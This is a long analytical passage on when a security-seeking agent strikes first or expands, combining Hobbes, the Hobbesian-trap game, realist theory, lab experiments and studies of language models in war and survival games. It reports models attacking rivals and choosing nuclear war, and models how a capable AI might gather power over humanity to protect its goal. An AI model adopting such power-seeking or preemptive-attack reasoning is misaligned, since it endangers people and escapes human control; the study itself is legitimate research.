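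One of the more speculative ideas is for a country to keep many of its AI chips abroad. It could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the country attacked anyone. This works only if the country can't recover the chips by force as it attacks. Other ideas are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that automatically disable important assets after a first strike. Both would need sensors that neither side could fool.

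A stronger guarantee would be to make aggression impossible, perhaps by building only AI systems that cannot or will not help with it. Adversaries would then have to verify that the known systems had these limits and that there were no secret systems. The limits would also have to carry over to every later system these systems helped to build, and to any inventions with military uses. Patell and Guest regard this as very difficult. They also warn that a way of permanently fixing an AI's behaviour could make mistakes or malicious aims permanent.

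They are more hopeful when adversaries are uncertain whether dominance is possible, who will achieve it and what the winner would want. A commitment then only has to make war look worse than waiting. The threshold model illustrates how much reassurance that takes. If a strike has an 80 per cent chance of success and the other hazards are 0.001 a year, an agreement that cuts the rival's hazard from 0.001 to below 0.00025 makes striking the worse choice for an agent that doesn't discount.

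Patell and Guest add that the commitment might only need to hold until others catch up. But for an agent whose goal has no end date, a temporary agreement is worth keeping only if the agent can renew it or use the time to build defences that will still work after the agreement ends.

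## How doubt about others' aims makes peaceful agents act aggressively

An agent that can't tell whether its rival is dangerous may decide to watch and wait. But the rival may be just as unsure about the agent, and less willing to wait. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes described how such doubt can lead people who want nothing from each other to attack.

Hobbes wrote that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others would be happy to live "within modest bounds", he argued, but could not survive long if they only defended themselves. He concluded that the most reasonable protection is "anticipation", which means mastering as many others as possible, by force or trickery, until nobody else is powerful enough to be a danger.

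Hobbes listed three causes of quarrel. Competition makes people attack for gain, glory makes them fight over trifles such as a smile or a different opinion, and diffidence, his word for distrust, makes them attack for safety. Only diffidence is a security motive. Two people who want to paint the same car different colours are in competition even if they understand each other perfectly. An owner who attacks a neighbour for laughing at the car is defending his reputation, which protects the car only if the laughter would have encouraged vandals.

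Hobbes pointed out that people arm themselves for journeys, lock their doors at night and lock their chests even against their own servants. This is good evidence that they distrust each other, but locking a chest harms nobody. To show that distrust makes anticipation, or striking first, reasonable, Hobbes needs the further claim that defence alone will fail. He supports it by pointing to people who seek conquest, and to the fact that even the weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. He also held that people should seek peace as long as they have some hope of getting it. That hope depends on how many people seek conquest and how everyone else reacts to them.

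### A game of greed and fear

*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) models Hobbes's argument as a game. Two agents each decide, once and at the same time, whether to attack or stay peaceful. "Attack" can also stand for buying weapons or moving into disputed territory. The table gives one agent's payoffs.

| | Rival attacks | Rival stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks | −c | μ − c |
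| Agent stays peaceful | −d | 0 |

An agent gains μ, which stands for greed, by attacking a peaceful rival. A peaceful agent loses d, which stands for fear, when it is attacked. Baliga and Sjöström assume that d is larger than μ, because conflict destroys value. An agent that attacks also lowers its own payoff by c, which presumably includes any reluctance to harm others. Each agent knows its own c but not its rival's, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum of c̄. Both agents know μ, d and c̄.

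An agent whose cost is below μ attacks whatever it expects the rival to do, and I will call it a true aggressor.

An agent whose cost is above d is a dove. It always stays peaceful, because attacking would harm it more than being attacked would. Agents with costs in between are wary. They prefer to stay peaceful if the rival does, but to attack if the rival attacks. If two wary agents knew each other's costs, they could agree to leave each other alone.

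Without that knowledge, an agent has to estimate the chance p that its rival will attack. Attacking is then the better choice if

c < μ + p(d − μ).

In an invented case with μ = 0.1, d = 5 and c̄ = 4.9, about 2 per cent of agents are true aggressors, and there are no doves because even the highest cost is below 5. Every agent knows that the true aggressors will attack, which raises the cost threshold below which agents attack from 0.1 to 0.2. Agents with costs between 0.1 and 0.2 would have kept the peace with a rival they trusted, but now they attack too. About 4 per cent of agents are then attackers, which raises the threshold to 0.3. Each further round adds 0.1, and after 49 rounds the threshold reaches 4.9 and everyone attacks. The rounds are steps of reasoning, so they can all take place before anyone has done anything hostile.

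Now let μ = 1, d = 5 and c̄ = 10. This time 10 per cent of agents are true aggressors, which raises the threshold from 1 to 1.4. That makes 14 per cent attackers and raises the threshold to 1.56. Each increase is only 40 per cent as large as the one before, and the threshold settles at

μc̄ / (c̄ − (d − μ)) ≈ 1.67,

so about 17 per cent of agents attack. There are five times as many true aggressors as in the first case and about a sixth as much aggression.

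The difference is that half the agents are now doves. Rearranging Baliga and Sjöström's formula gives a simple rule for cases like these:

share that attacks = true aggressors / (true aggressors + doves).

In the second case, the share of agents that attack is 10/(10 + 50), or 17 per cent. In the first case it is 100 per cent, because there are no doves. Even a few doves would greatly lower that share. If the maximum cost were 5.1 instead of 4.9, about 2 per cent of agents would be doves and only half of all agents would attack.

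An agent that cares only about having one red car is unlikely to be a dove. If staying peaceful means losing the car to an attacker, attacking first can't leave the agent any worse off. Having a satiable goal doesn't make it more peaceful in this situation, but caring about the people who would get hurt might.

The model makes attacking look safer than it usually is, because an agent that attacks never suffers the loss d, even if its rival attacks too. Suppose instead that both sides lose an extra 2 units when they attack each other. In the first case, the 39 per cent of agents with costs above 3 would then become doves, and the share that attacks would fall from 100 to 5 per cent. An agent that could easily lose its car in a fight therefore has much less reason to start one.

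### What the chain reaction needs

The contagion also depends on costs being evenly spread. Suppose that 2 per cent of agents are true aggressors, as in the first case, but everyone else has a cost of at least 1. The true aggressors raise the threshold only to 0.2, which affects nobody, and the rest can stay at peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, contrast their model with one by Andrew Kydd that has only greedy states and security seekers, where a small number of greedy states gives the security seekers no reason to arm. Whether aggression spreads therefore depends on how many agents are almost aggressive, as well as how many are truly aggressive, and nobody has a good way of measuring either.

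The contagion also requires doubt on both sides, so it could not start if everyone knew one side's cost. With the numbers of the first case, a known cost above 0.2 would be enough to keep the peace. The other side could then safely stay peaceful unless it was a true aggressor, and the first side would accept the 2 per cent risk that it was. *Leviathan*'s peaceful majority might therefore stay peaceful if just one party's aims were easy to read.

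If μ is zero and everyone knows it, there are no true aggressors to set off the chain of reasoning. Peace is then an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by attacking as long as the others stay peaceful. In the first case, universal attack also remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects an attack still prefers to attack. Fear alone can therefore keep a conflict going in this model, but conflict is unavoidable only if there is at least a possibility that some agent gains by attacking a peaceful rival.

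μ most obviously represents an expansionist's gains, but it can also represent others. An agent might want the same car to be blue, which is a bounded goal. Or it might want to remove a growing rival for good, before the rival becomes too strong. In that case its "greed" is a wish for safety. But removing a rival that was certain never to become dangerous would add no safety, so this motive also depends on somebody's possible hostility, now or later.

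### When talk helps

Wary agents cannot reassure each other just by saying that they are peaceful. Every agent wants its rival to stay peaceful, including true aggressors, so they would all send the same message and nobody would learn anything from it.

Baliga and Sjöström found a less obvious arrangement that works without any way of enforcing promises. Before acting, each agent says either "Hawk" or "Dove", with no penalty for either message. The agents least reluctant to attack, including all the true aggressors, say "Dove" and then attack. Slightly more reluctant agents say "Hawk". The rest say "Dove" and attack only if the rival says "Hawk". Two agents that both say "Hawk" leave each other alone, because each knows that a true aggressor would have said "Dove". If one says "Hawk" and the other "Dove", both attack.

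Moderately aggressive agents say "Hawk" because they care most about matching the rival's action, and sending that message always lets them know what the rival will do. The most aggressive agents have less use for this information because they will attack anyway. Once the moderately aggressive agents have identified themselves, the chain reaction has fewer steps. An agent that sincerely says "Dove" and hears "Dove" in return faces either a very aggressive rival or another sincere one. If very aggressive rivals are rare enough, it can risk acting peacefully.

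Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for d = 5 and c̄ = 4.9 gives the following results. Without messages, every agent in all three rows would attack.

| True aggressors | Agents that say "Dove" and attack | Chance of peace between two agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 37% |
| 0.2% | 21% | 61% |
| 0.02% | 9% | 83% |

Talk helps in every row, but peace becomes nearly certain only when true aggressors are extremely rare. If they are common, no message can persuade a wary agent to trust its rival. Both agents must also understand that two threats mean peace while one threat and one friendly message mean war, and strangers might not arrive at that convention. There is always another equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

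Baliga and Sjöström compare the insincere "Dove" to Hitler's signing of a 1935 naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35 per cent of the British. British leaders knew they couldn't easily assess his true strength but thought the risk worth taking. Both sides may have been sincere in signing the 1963 test ban treaty. These examples show that governments have used both tactics, but don't test the model's numbers.

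A third party's statements can make matters worse. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, an extremist who enjoys conflict and knows how reluctant one side is to attack can use a single hostile announcement to push both sides towards attacking. This works even though everyone knows what the extremist wants, because each side expects the other to react to the announcement and so can't safely be the only one to ignore it. The extremist's silence is also alarming, since it may mean that the side the extremist knows about is already aggressive enough to need no encouragement.

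Thucydides described envoys who appealed to similar fears. Corcyra's told Athens that war with Sparta was coming anyway, while Corinth's urged Sparta to act before Athens grew stronger. But it is hard to tell from history how much fear contributed to a war. Baliga and Sjöström mention Russia's wish to control the Turkish Straits, which could be explained by insecurity or greed. Laboratory experiments can separate the two motives more clearly.

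### The security dilemma

The agents' weapons and defences are fixed in the game, but in practice an agent that tries to protect itself may change how much others have to fear. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them seek power to escape the power of others, which makes the others less secure and leads them to prepare for the worst.

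Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, defines the dilemma as the fact that many ways of making one state safer make other states less safe. Some protections, such as bars on a window, don't threaten the neighbours. But the large navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. In the second case of the game, raising the loss d from 5 to 8 would increase the share of agents that attack from 17 to 33 per cent. Raising it to 10 would leave no doves, and everyone would attack.

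Jervis thinks that the fear of being exploited is the strongest force behind the security dilemma. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was a stable island and could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. By then Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger, so its leaders claimed a right to interfere in their neighbours' internal affairs. An agent whose goal fails permanently if its car is blue for a single afternoon is more like Austria than Britain, and has reason to act on much weaker suspicions than an agent that can repaint its car after an attack.

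Arming can also change what others believe. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its neighbour is greedy, and the neighbour buys a laser. If a peaceful neighbour would certainly have bought one too, the agent learns nothing from the purchase. But if a peaceful neighbour would have bought one only half the time, the chance that this one is greedy rises to 18 per cent. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) notes that suspicion can begin to spiral in this way if the agent merely thinks its neighbour might already feel safe. The agent knows that it is harmless, and may wrongly assume that the neighbour knows this too.

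Scholars disagree about how often the security dilemma arises. Jervis thinks it varies in strength and eases when defence is easier than attack. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato (2026) argues that great powers always face it and almost always respond by competing.

### Schweller's objection

The political scientist Randall Schweller argued in 1996 that there is no real security dilemma. If all states want only security and know this about each other, they are safe. If some states are greedy, the others are arming against a real aggressor, so the danger they face is not a security dilemma.

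The second half of the objection leaves out how far fear can spread beyond the aggressors. In the first case of the game, 98 per cent of agents are not true aggressors, yet they all attack. If agents meet at random, 96 per cent of fights are between agents that would both have preferred peace. Aggressors, or at least the possibility of them, set off the conflict, but most of the damage comes from agents that could have trusted each other.

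The first half is stronger, and fits the result that peace is possible when everyone knows that μ is zero. But it requires a lot of knowledge. Glaser points out that a state that wants only security may still go to war to get it, so its neighbour needs to know both that the state is not greedy and that it is not afraid. Two owners who each want only to keep their own car red could still fight if each thought the other was frightened enough to strike first.

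Even perfect knowledge of others' present aims may not reassure a peaceful agent, because those aims can change. Jervis observes that leaders who are satisfied today can't bind themselves or their successors to stay satisfied, which is close to what Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. If the car has to stay red for ever, its owner needs either to know that no neighbour will ever want it blue or to have a defence that will still work if one does.

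## What people and AI systems do when attack brings only safety

If two neighbours each want only to keep their own car red, the only thing either can gain by attacking the other is protection against an attack. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, invented a game to test how people behave in this situation. In the game, the mere possibility of an attack led many people to strike first.

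### A game with nothing to win

*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the original game. Two players each started with 1,500 yen and had a limited time to decide whether to press a button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money. The first to press paid 100 yen, and the other player lost 1,000 yen and could no longer press. None of the 1,000 yen went to the player who pressed.

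Let p be the chance that the other player will press. Holding back is then worth 1,500 − 1,000p yen on average. A player who is sure of getting in first keeps 1,400 yen by striking, so striking is worth more only if p is above 10 per cent. In practice, players who both press have to race. If each is equally likely to win, striking is worth 1,400 − 450p yen on average, and the threshold rises to about 18 per cent. Two players therefore have reason to strike if they expect each other to attack, but not if they expect peace.

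Spite could also explain a strike, since a successful striker ends up 900 yen ahead of the victim. To separate spite from fear, Simunovic and her colleagues ran another version in which only one of the two players could press. Only one of 26 participants pressed, compared with almost half in the ordinary version. Very few people would pay to hurt a harmless stranger, so most of the strikes in the ordinary version probably came from fear.

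If 45 per cent of players strike, those who hold back earn an average of 1,050 yen and those who strike earn about 1,200. Striking was therefore the right choice for someone who expected the others to strike out of fear, although everyone would have earned more if nobody had struck.

This is some evidence against Schweller's claim that states are safe if they want only security and know this about each other. The players could see that neither would profit from an attack. But they couldn't tell whether the other player was spiteful or afraid, and that uncertainty was enough to make many of them attack.

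But the game makes striking unusually attractive. A strike costs a fifteenth of the player's money and always works if it comes first. A player whose rival strikes first is no worse off for having tried, whereas an agent whose attack fails could lose its car.

### Strangers, groups and national rivals

In the 2017 experiment, Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi reduced the starting sum to 1,000 yen and the victim's loss to 500. This raises the threshold for striking to a 33 per cent chance of being struck, if both players are equally likely to strike first. They put 176 Japanese students into two groups after asking them to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The share who struck was 19.3 per cent, whether or not the other player belonged to their own group. At that rate, striking earned less on average than holding back, about 861 yen compared with 904.

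The smaller loss may have made players less afraid, but the threshold doesn't predict behaviour well across experiments. In *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016), players started with 500 yen and a victim lost 400, so the threshold was 40 per cent. About 40 per cent of individuals who faced another individual still struck.

That study also let groups of three discuss what to do and share one button. Individuals struck groups about as often as they struck each other, while groups struck individuals about twice as often. Its designers had expected people to strike groups more often than individuals, because people tend to think groups are more aggressive. A group's button was no more powerful than an individual's, but a group stood to lose 1,200 yen in total and an individual only 400. The groups may have struck because they had more to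 lose, or because they assumed that a person facing three opponents would be frightened. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either would mean more danger for a weak party facing a much larger one that has a lot to protect.

In *War or Peace?* (Jing, Gries and colleagues, 2017), 320 students in the United States, China and Japan played one another in a version of the game where the victim lost everything. Chinese students struck Japanese players 20 percentage points more often than they struck other Chinese players, and Japanese students struck Chinese players 25 points more often than other Japanese players. The American students struck all three nationalities at almost the same rate.

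On average, students in all three countries expected at least a third of their opponents to strike, and the Americans and Japanese expected more than half to do so. Striking was worthwhile if the chance of the opponent striking was above roughly 18 to 25 per cent, depending on the country. Yet students often struck less frequently than they expected their opponents to, which Jing and colleagues think may reflect fairness or morality. An agent that cares only about its car has no such reason to hold back, so people may be more peaceful than a pure maintenance agent with the same beliefs.

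Jing and colleagues then offered a different button to the players who had struck. It cost both sides the same small amount and left each of them with something. Most players in each country switched to it. The two buttons were worth the same to the striker, so the players who switched must have cared at least a little about what happened to their opponent. An agent completely indifferent to others has no reason to prefer the new button.

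Some 24 per cent of all the Japanese students kept to the harmful strike against a Chinese player, and 15 per cent of the Chinese students did so against a Japanese player. The desire for safety can't explain those choices, so a history of rivalry brings in other motives even in this game.

### An arms race in the laboratory

The games above gave players no time to arm or build trust. *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) gave pairs of players 13 rounds. In each of the first 12, a player won between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars in a lottery and could spend a dollar on a rocket. A player with more rockets than the other could pay $1.50 to strike. The victim lost all earlier lottery winnings and 90 per cent of any later ones, and could never strike back. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike by either ruined both.

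Players who care only about money, and know this about each other, should never arm or strike, but the actual players did not behave this way. A strike in the last round costs $1.50 and gains the attacker nothing, so nobody needs rockets for protection in that round. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the start.

| Version of the game | Pairs | Pairs in which someone struck |
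|---|---|---|
| Both players see each other's rockets | 29 | 13 (45%) |
| Neither sees the other's rockets | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 30 | 21 (70%) |
| The same head start, plus trade | 26 | 7 (27%) |

In the first version, one player got ahead in 17 pairs. Nine of these leaders struck immediately and four struck later. The strikes were preventive, since the player with fewer rockets couldn't have harmed the leader at that moment but might have caught up. Fear was one possible motive, but a leader who expected the other player to keep buying rockets could also save money by striking once instead of arming every round. McBride and Skaperdas's players had the same reason for choosing conflict. Three of the 13 strikes came in the final round, when the leader had no later rounds to protect.

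Players who started half a rocket ahead had good reason to arm or strike right away. Four of them did neither in the first round, and their opponents overtook and ruined all four. But a larger lead made restraint safer. In seven of the nine pairs that stayed at peace, one player was at least one and a half rockets ahead. Since nobody could buy more than one rocket per round, a player with that lead could wait to see what the other did and still strike in time. Peaceful players may also have been more willing to let such a gap develop. A very capable agent with a maintenance goal might have a similar lead over humanity, at least until somebody builds another such agent.

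Hiding the rockets reduced strikes because a player could never be sure of having more than the other. In 16 pairs, one player got ahead without knowing it, and none of those players struck. This complicates the case for watching a rival closely, since an agent that does so may learn that its rival is harmless but may also learn when an attack would succeed.

Trade also reduced strikes. In the version with trade, each pair could share seven dollars per round instead of their lottery winnings if they agreed how to divide it, and they usually divided it evenly. A strike ended the trade, so the winner gave up the gains from later rounds as well as the $1.50. The remaining strikes suggest that some players would give up those gains for safety.

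Each of these games has only two sides, and a successful strike removes the danger for good. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) proves that a case for striking first can fail if it ignores unseen third parties and there is an even chance that one of them will act.

### Language models in games of attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini play a game in which each agent chose in every period to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game. Each model played 20 games in each of four conditions, so there were 80 games per condition. The last column of the table below combines his counts of games with one, two or three attackers.

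| Condition | Games that ended in war | Agents that attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65% | 49% |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 62% |
| Two agents, known end after ten periods | 100% | 83% |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% | 26% |

Adding a third agent makes war more likely even if nobody changes their behaviour, because one attacker is enough to start it. But the share of agents that attacked also rose, so the models did behave more aggressively. Exchanging messages made them less aggressive, although nothing forced an agent to keep its word.

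Chupilkin told the models that the best outcome was to attack an agent that did nothing, followed by peace, then a mutual attack, and that the worst was to do nothing while the other attacked. Attacking therefore gives a better result in any single period whatever the other agent does, so even a fearless agent would have a reason to attack. GPT-5 wrote that attacking "guarantees I avoid the worst payoff", which is an argument from safety, but attacking also gave it a chance of the best payoff.

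The mixture of greed and fear matters most for the games with a known end. If agents gain by attacking in the last period, each expects an attack then and has less reason to keep the peace in the period before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first, when 60 of the 80 wars began. If attack brings only safety, two agents that trust each other have no reason to attack even in the last period, so they don't expect an attack that would give them reason to attack earlier. The 100 per cent war rate is therefore poor evidence about an agent that only wants to protect something.

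The average also combines very different results across models. Sonnet started no wars in the first condition, while the other three models went to war in 52 of their 60 games. Almost all those wars began in the first period, before the agents had learned anything about each other.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed models in a simulated world where agents use up energy and die when it runs out. In one test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave away some of its energy.

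An attack in this world killed the other agent and took its energy, so a starving agent would have had reason to attack even a neighbour that could never harm it. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83 to 17 per cent. An agent with a settled goal of staying alive would presumably not drop it because of one sentence. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

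In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 simulated nuclear crises in which more recent models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival states. In a scenario about fear of a first strike, Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn. Claude often threatened to go that far but never did. None of the models chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when they were losing.

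GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17 per cent of its open-ended games. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. Still, the pattern fits an agent that restrains itself until waiting means certain loss. Most of the games involved territory, alliances or prestige, and each had a winner, so the models may have been playing to win.

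The stag hunt comes closer to testing fear alone, because defecting protects a player but earns less than mutual cooperation. In the version in *NetworkGames* (2025), each player gets 5 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the other player will defect is above two thirds. Language-model agents cooperated 52.7 per cent of the time. They defected far more often than made sense given the payoffs and how the others played.

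The experimenters had given the agents personalities, and "feeling" types cooperated significantly more than "thinking" types, so the result depends partly on the characters the models were playing. The models themselves also differ widely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In games that reward cheating, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were more alike in six coordination games, two of which were stag hunts. A model's willingness to forgo a gain may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves when attack brings only safety.

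### How often states strike first

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 1995 that preemptive wars in the strict sense almost never happen. He counted only three wars of this kind between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. That is far fewer than we would expect if fear of an imminent attack affected governments as it did Simunovic's players.

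Preventive wars may be much more common, as A. J. P. Taylor's claim about the great powers suggests, but they are hard to count because almost any attacker can say that it feared its rival's growth. Governments also blur the line between preemption and prevention. The Bush administration spoke of preemption before it invaded Iraq in 2003. As Jing and colleagues note, it wanted to remove a perceived threat from weapons of mass destruction that nobody proved to exist. By the strict definition, the invasion was preventive, since Iraq was not about to attack.

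A list of wars also leaves out the attacks that leaders considered and rejected. Although Eisenhower worried about the cost of deterrence, the United States never attacked the Soviet Union. Jing and colleagues point out that the United States replaced Britain as the leading power without a war between them. Such cases make preventive attack look less compelling than a list of wars does.

Individuals sometimes held back under extreme pressure to act. Abbink and colleagues recall Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early warning system showed five incoming American missiles in 1983. He decided it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. He later said he had guessed.

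Governments that considered striking first had to think about retaliation, allies and their own citizens, and they could rarely hope to remove a rival permanently with one attack. An AI that could permanently remove a rival at little risk would lack most of these reasons for restraint, but an AI that had to fear retaliation would be much more like the Cold War powers, which prepared for war with each other for decades without either side starting it.

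## Where protection stops and expansion begins

### When more power stops adding safety

An agent that gathers power to protect a red car faces the security dilemma, since its power may alarm its neighbours. Suppose the yearly hazard to the car is

h(x) = b + r·exp(−kx) + s·x.

Here x is the power the agent has acquired, and b is the danger that power can't affect. Rivals add a hazard of r if the agent has no extra power, and k sets how quickly power reduces it. The last term is danger that the agent brings on itself, since each unit of power adds a further hazard of s. Let b and r both be 0.001, k be 0.1 and s be 0.00001. (The formula and numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that the agent gets its power at once and without a fight.)

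| Power acquired | Hazard from rivals | Hazard from the agent's own power | Expected time the car stays red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 0 | 500 years |
| 10 | 0.00037 | 0.00010 | 681 years |
| 23 | 0.00010 | 0.00023 | 752 years |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.00050 | 664 years |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.00100 | 500 years |
| 200 | almost 0 | 0.00200 | 333 years |

Danger is lowest at x = ln(rk/s)/k, or about 23 units, where another unit would add as much danger as it removed. An agent that continues to 100 units is no safer than when it started.

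If power provoked nobody, so that s was zero, the agent would have no stopping point, because every further unit would remove a little more of the danger from rivals. But the gains would soon become tiny. With 69 units the car would last an expected 999 years, and no amount of power could raise that above 1,000. Even a small sacrifice for each unit would then be enough to stop the agent. If each unit meant giving up something the agent valued as much as one year of a red car, it would stop at 46 units. On the same terms, an agent that discounted the future at 5 per cent a year wouldn't acquire any.

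If s is 0.0001 or more, the first unit adds at least as much danger as it removes, so no expansion is worthwhile. Between these extremes, making each unit a tenth as provocative adds only 23 units to the best amount. So the third premise of the argument from defence fails at some point for any s above zero. A rival that keeps growing, as in the growth model, raises r, and each tenfold rise in r moves that point out by another 23 units.

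### How power creates danger

The extra danger can come from longer borders, delegates and frightened neighbours. A larger territory has a longer border to guard, but the border grows more slowly than the territory. Doubling the volume of a sphere increases its surface area by only 59 per cent, so a linear term such as s·x probably overstates this part of the danger for a large agent.

Delegates may be a better fit. An agent that holds distant places needs delegates to run them, and the delegates' aims may drift. An s of 0.00001 could mean that the delegates at each new outpost have a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of turning on the agent and destroying the car. Careful supervision of the kind Forethought recommends would reduce this risk, but it would not calm the neighbours.

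The risk that alarmed neighbours form a coalition is the hardest part to estimate. Ten neighbours who are each too weak to resist alone may do nothing for a long time, then combine once they all see the agent as the main danger. The hazard would then jump instead of rising steadily, and an agent that judged it from the reaction to its first few units could badly underestimate it.

Other costs, such as the upkeep of soldiers and the loss of trade, matter even if they don't endanger the car.

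### The case for staying compact

Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that costs like these would keep most advanced civilisations small. He contrasts an "empire-state", which spreads among the stars without limit, with a "city-state", which stays around its home star and perhaps a few others and concentrates on using resources well. A scattered civilisation loses efficiency because signals take so long to cross it. If others already occupy the places it wants, it has to fight for them, and an arms race diverts resources from its goals. A civilisation with large armies is also tempted to use force against its own citizens.

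A civilisation can stay compact without running out of energy. Fusion in stars turns less than 1 per cent of their mass into usable energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much. He also expects a city-state to watch the galaxy closely with telescopes and tiny probes, much as Greek cities kept agents and scouts abroad. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) mentions a related proposal by Haqq-Misra and Baum that the difficulty of sustaining growth makes large-scale interstellar expansion infeasible, though a civilisation might still spread very slowly.

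These are good reasons to think that expansion has drawbacks. They are weaker evidence about an agent with dangerous rivals, because Ćirković defines his civilisations as immune to nearly every threat to their existence. That amounts to setting r close to zero, and an agent without rivals has no reason to gather power in the stopping-point model either. His argument about motives has a similar gap. He expects the urge to spread to fade once minds no longer depend on biology, since it comes from natural selection, but a machine that wants to keep a car red has a non-biological reason to fear rivals.

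Ćirković also points out that history contains countless city-states and no more than two dozen empires. He admits this is his weakest argument. Many of those city-states lost their independence to larger neighbours, so their number doesn't show that staying small kept them safe. He does mention one possible protection, Parkinson's suggestion that efficient city-states could contain a would-be empire. Containment would raise the empire's s, but the city-states would need enough power beyond their own borders to achieve it.

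### Three tests for an expansionist

Suppose an agent has taken over a neighbouring star system and says it did so to protect its car. Whether the agent is expansionist depends on which test we use.

One test is the agent's final aim. In *The Sociology of Imperialism*, Schumpeter (1918) uses "imperialism" for aggressiveness that isn't explained by the aims of the moment, as when people "desire expansion for the sake of expanding". By this standard, an agent that seizes a whole galaxy is still a protector if it wants the galaxy only to defend its car. A Mises Institute column objects that few real cases fit Schumpeter's definition, and that most people want an explanation of territorial expansion as it actually happened.

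A second test is the agent's conduct, meaning what it takes and whom it harms. This test classifies the galaxy-sized protector as expanding, but it can't show how far an agent will go. In the stopping-point model, an agent that will stop at 23 units and one that will never stop behave identically until they reach the 23rd unit.

Another test is what the agent would do if the threat vanished. When r is zero and s is above zero, the best amount of power is none. A pure protector would then give up the power it had gathered, or at least stop adding to it, while an expansionist would keep gathering more. This test separates the two kinds of agent most clearly, and it matches the definition of a security motive.

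Waiting to see whether the agent stops once it faces no threat may not help the people in its path. If it sees them as the threat, they can't find out until it has conquered or destroyed them. If it fears anyone who might someday build a rival, the threat lasts as long as such people exist. The agent's final aim is also hidden, and an expansionist has every reason to claim that it is only defending itself. Even if its motive were known, people who lose their homes lose just as much whether the attacker acted from fear or greed.

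The agent's motives would still matter to its rivals if they could discover them, because a protector might accept something other than their land. For example, they could offer to lock up all the blue paint and give the agent the key. If the agent refuses an offer that would make its car at least as safe as conquest would, it is probably after something else. But a protector that doesn't trust the offer will also refuse it.

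### How much power security needs

Realist political scientists explain international politics mainly by the absence of any authority above states. They have long been divided over where a state that wants only security should stop expanding. Both sides assume that states want to survive, have some ability to attack and can never be certain of one another's intentions.

Kenneth Waltz, the leading defensive realist, argued in 1979 that a state's first concern is to keep its position rather than to gain as much power as possible. Other states usually combine against one that tries to dominate them, so past a certain point more power makes a state less safe. Defensive realists cite Japan, whose rapid conquests from the 1930s ended in collapse, and the First World War, when governments wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. They add that conquered populations resist, and that a state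 whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike is very hard to conquer.

John Mearsheimer, an offensive realist, replied in 2001 that a state can't tell how much power is enough, so the safest position is to be the only great power around. He thinks coalitions form slowly because each member hopes another will do the fighting. His main example of success is the United States, which came to dominate the Americas without provoking an effective coalition against it. He also cites a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39, or about 62 per cent. That rate would meet some of the earlier model's thresholds for a strike but not others, and a state that wins a war may still be unsafe afterwards.

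Even Mearsheimer thinks states' expansion has a limit. In his view, oceans make it nearly impossible to dominate the whole world, so a state that controls its own region tries to stop other states from controlling theirs. Christopher Layne doubts this, because the same oceans don't seem to stop a distant rival from threatening the United States. Critics also point out that Germany has not come to dominate Europe since the Cold War, although the theory implies that it would.

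In the stopping-point model, defensive realists expect s to be large, while offensive realists expect it to be small, or to disappear once nobody is left who could form a coalition. Suppose our agent has its 23 units, and all provocation would end at 200. If it can gain one unit a year, climbing to 200 gives the car an expected 840 years, compared with 752 if it stays where it is. If it can gain only one unit every ten years, the climb gives about 600 years, because the agent spends too long powerful enough to frighten everyone but too weak to defeat them. An agent that could become dominant very quickly therefore has much more reason to try than the states on which defensive realists base their case, but it also needs to be right about where the danger ends.

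### Rome and defensive imperialism

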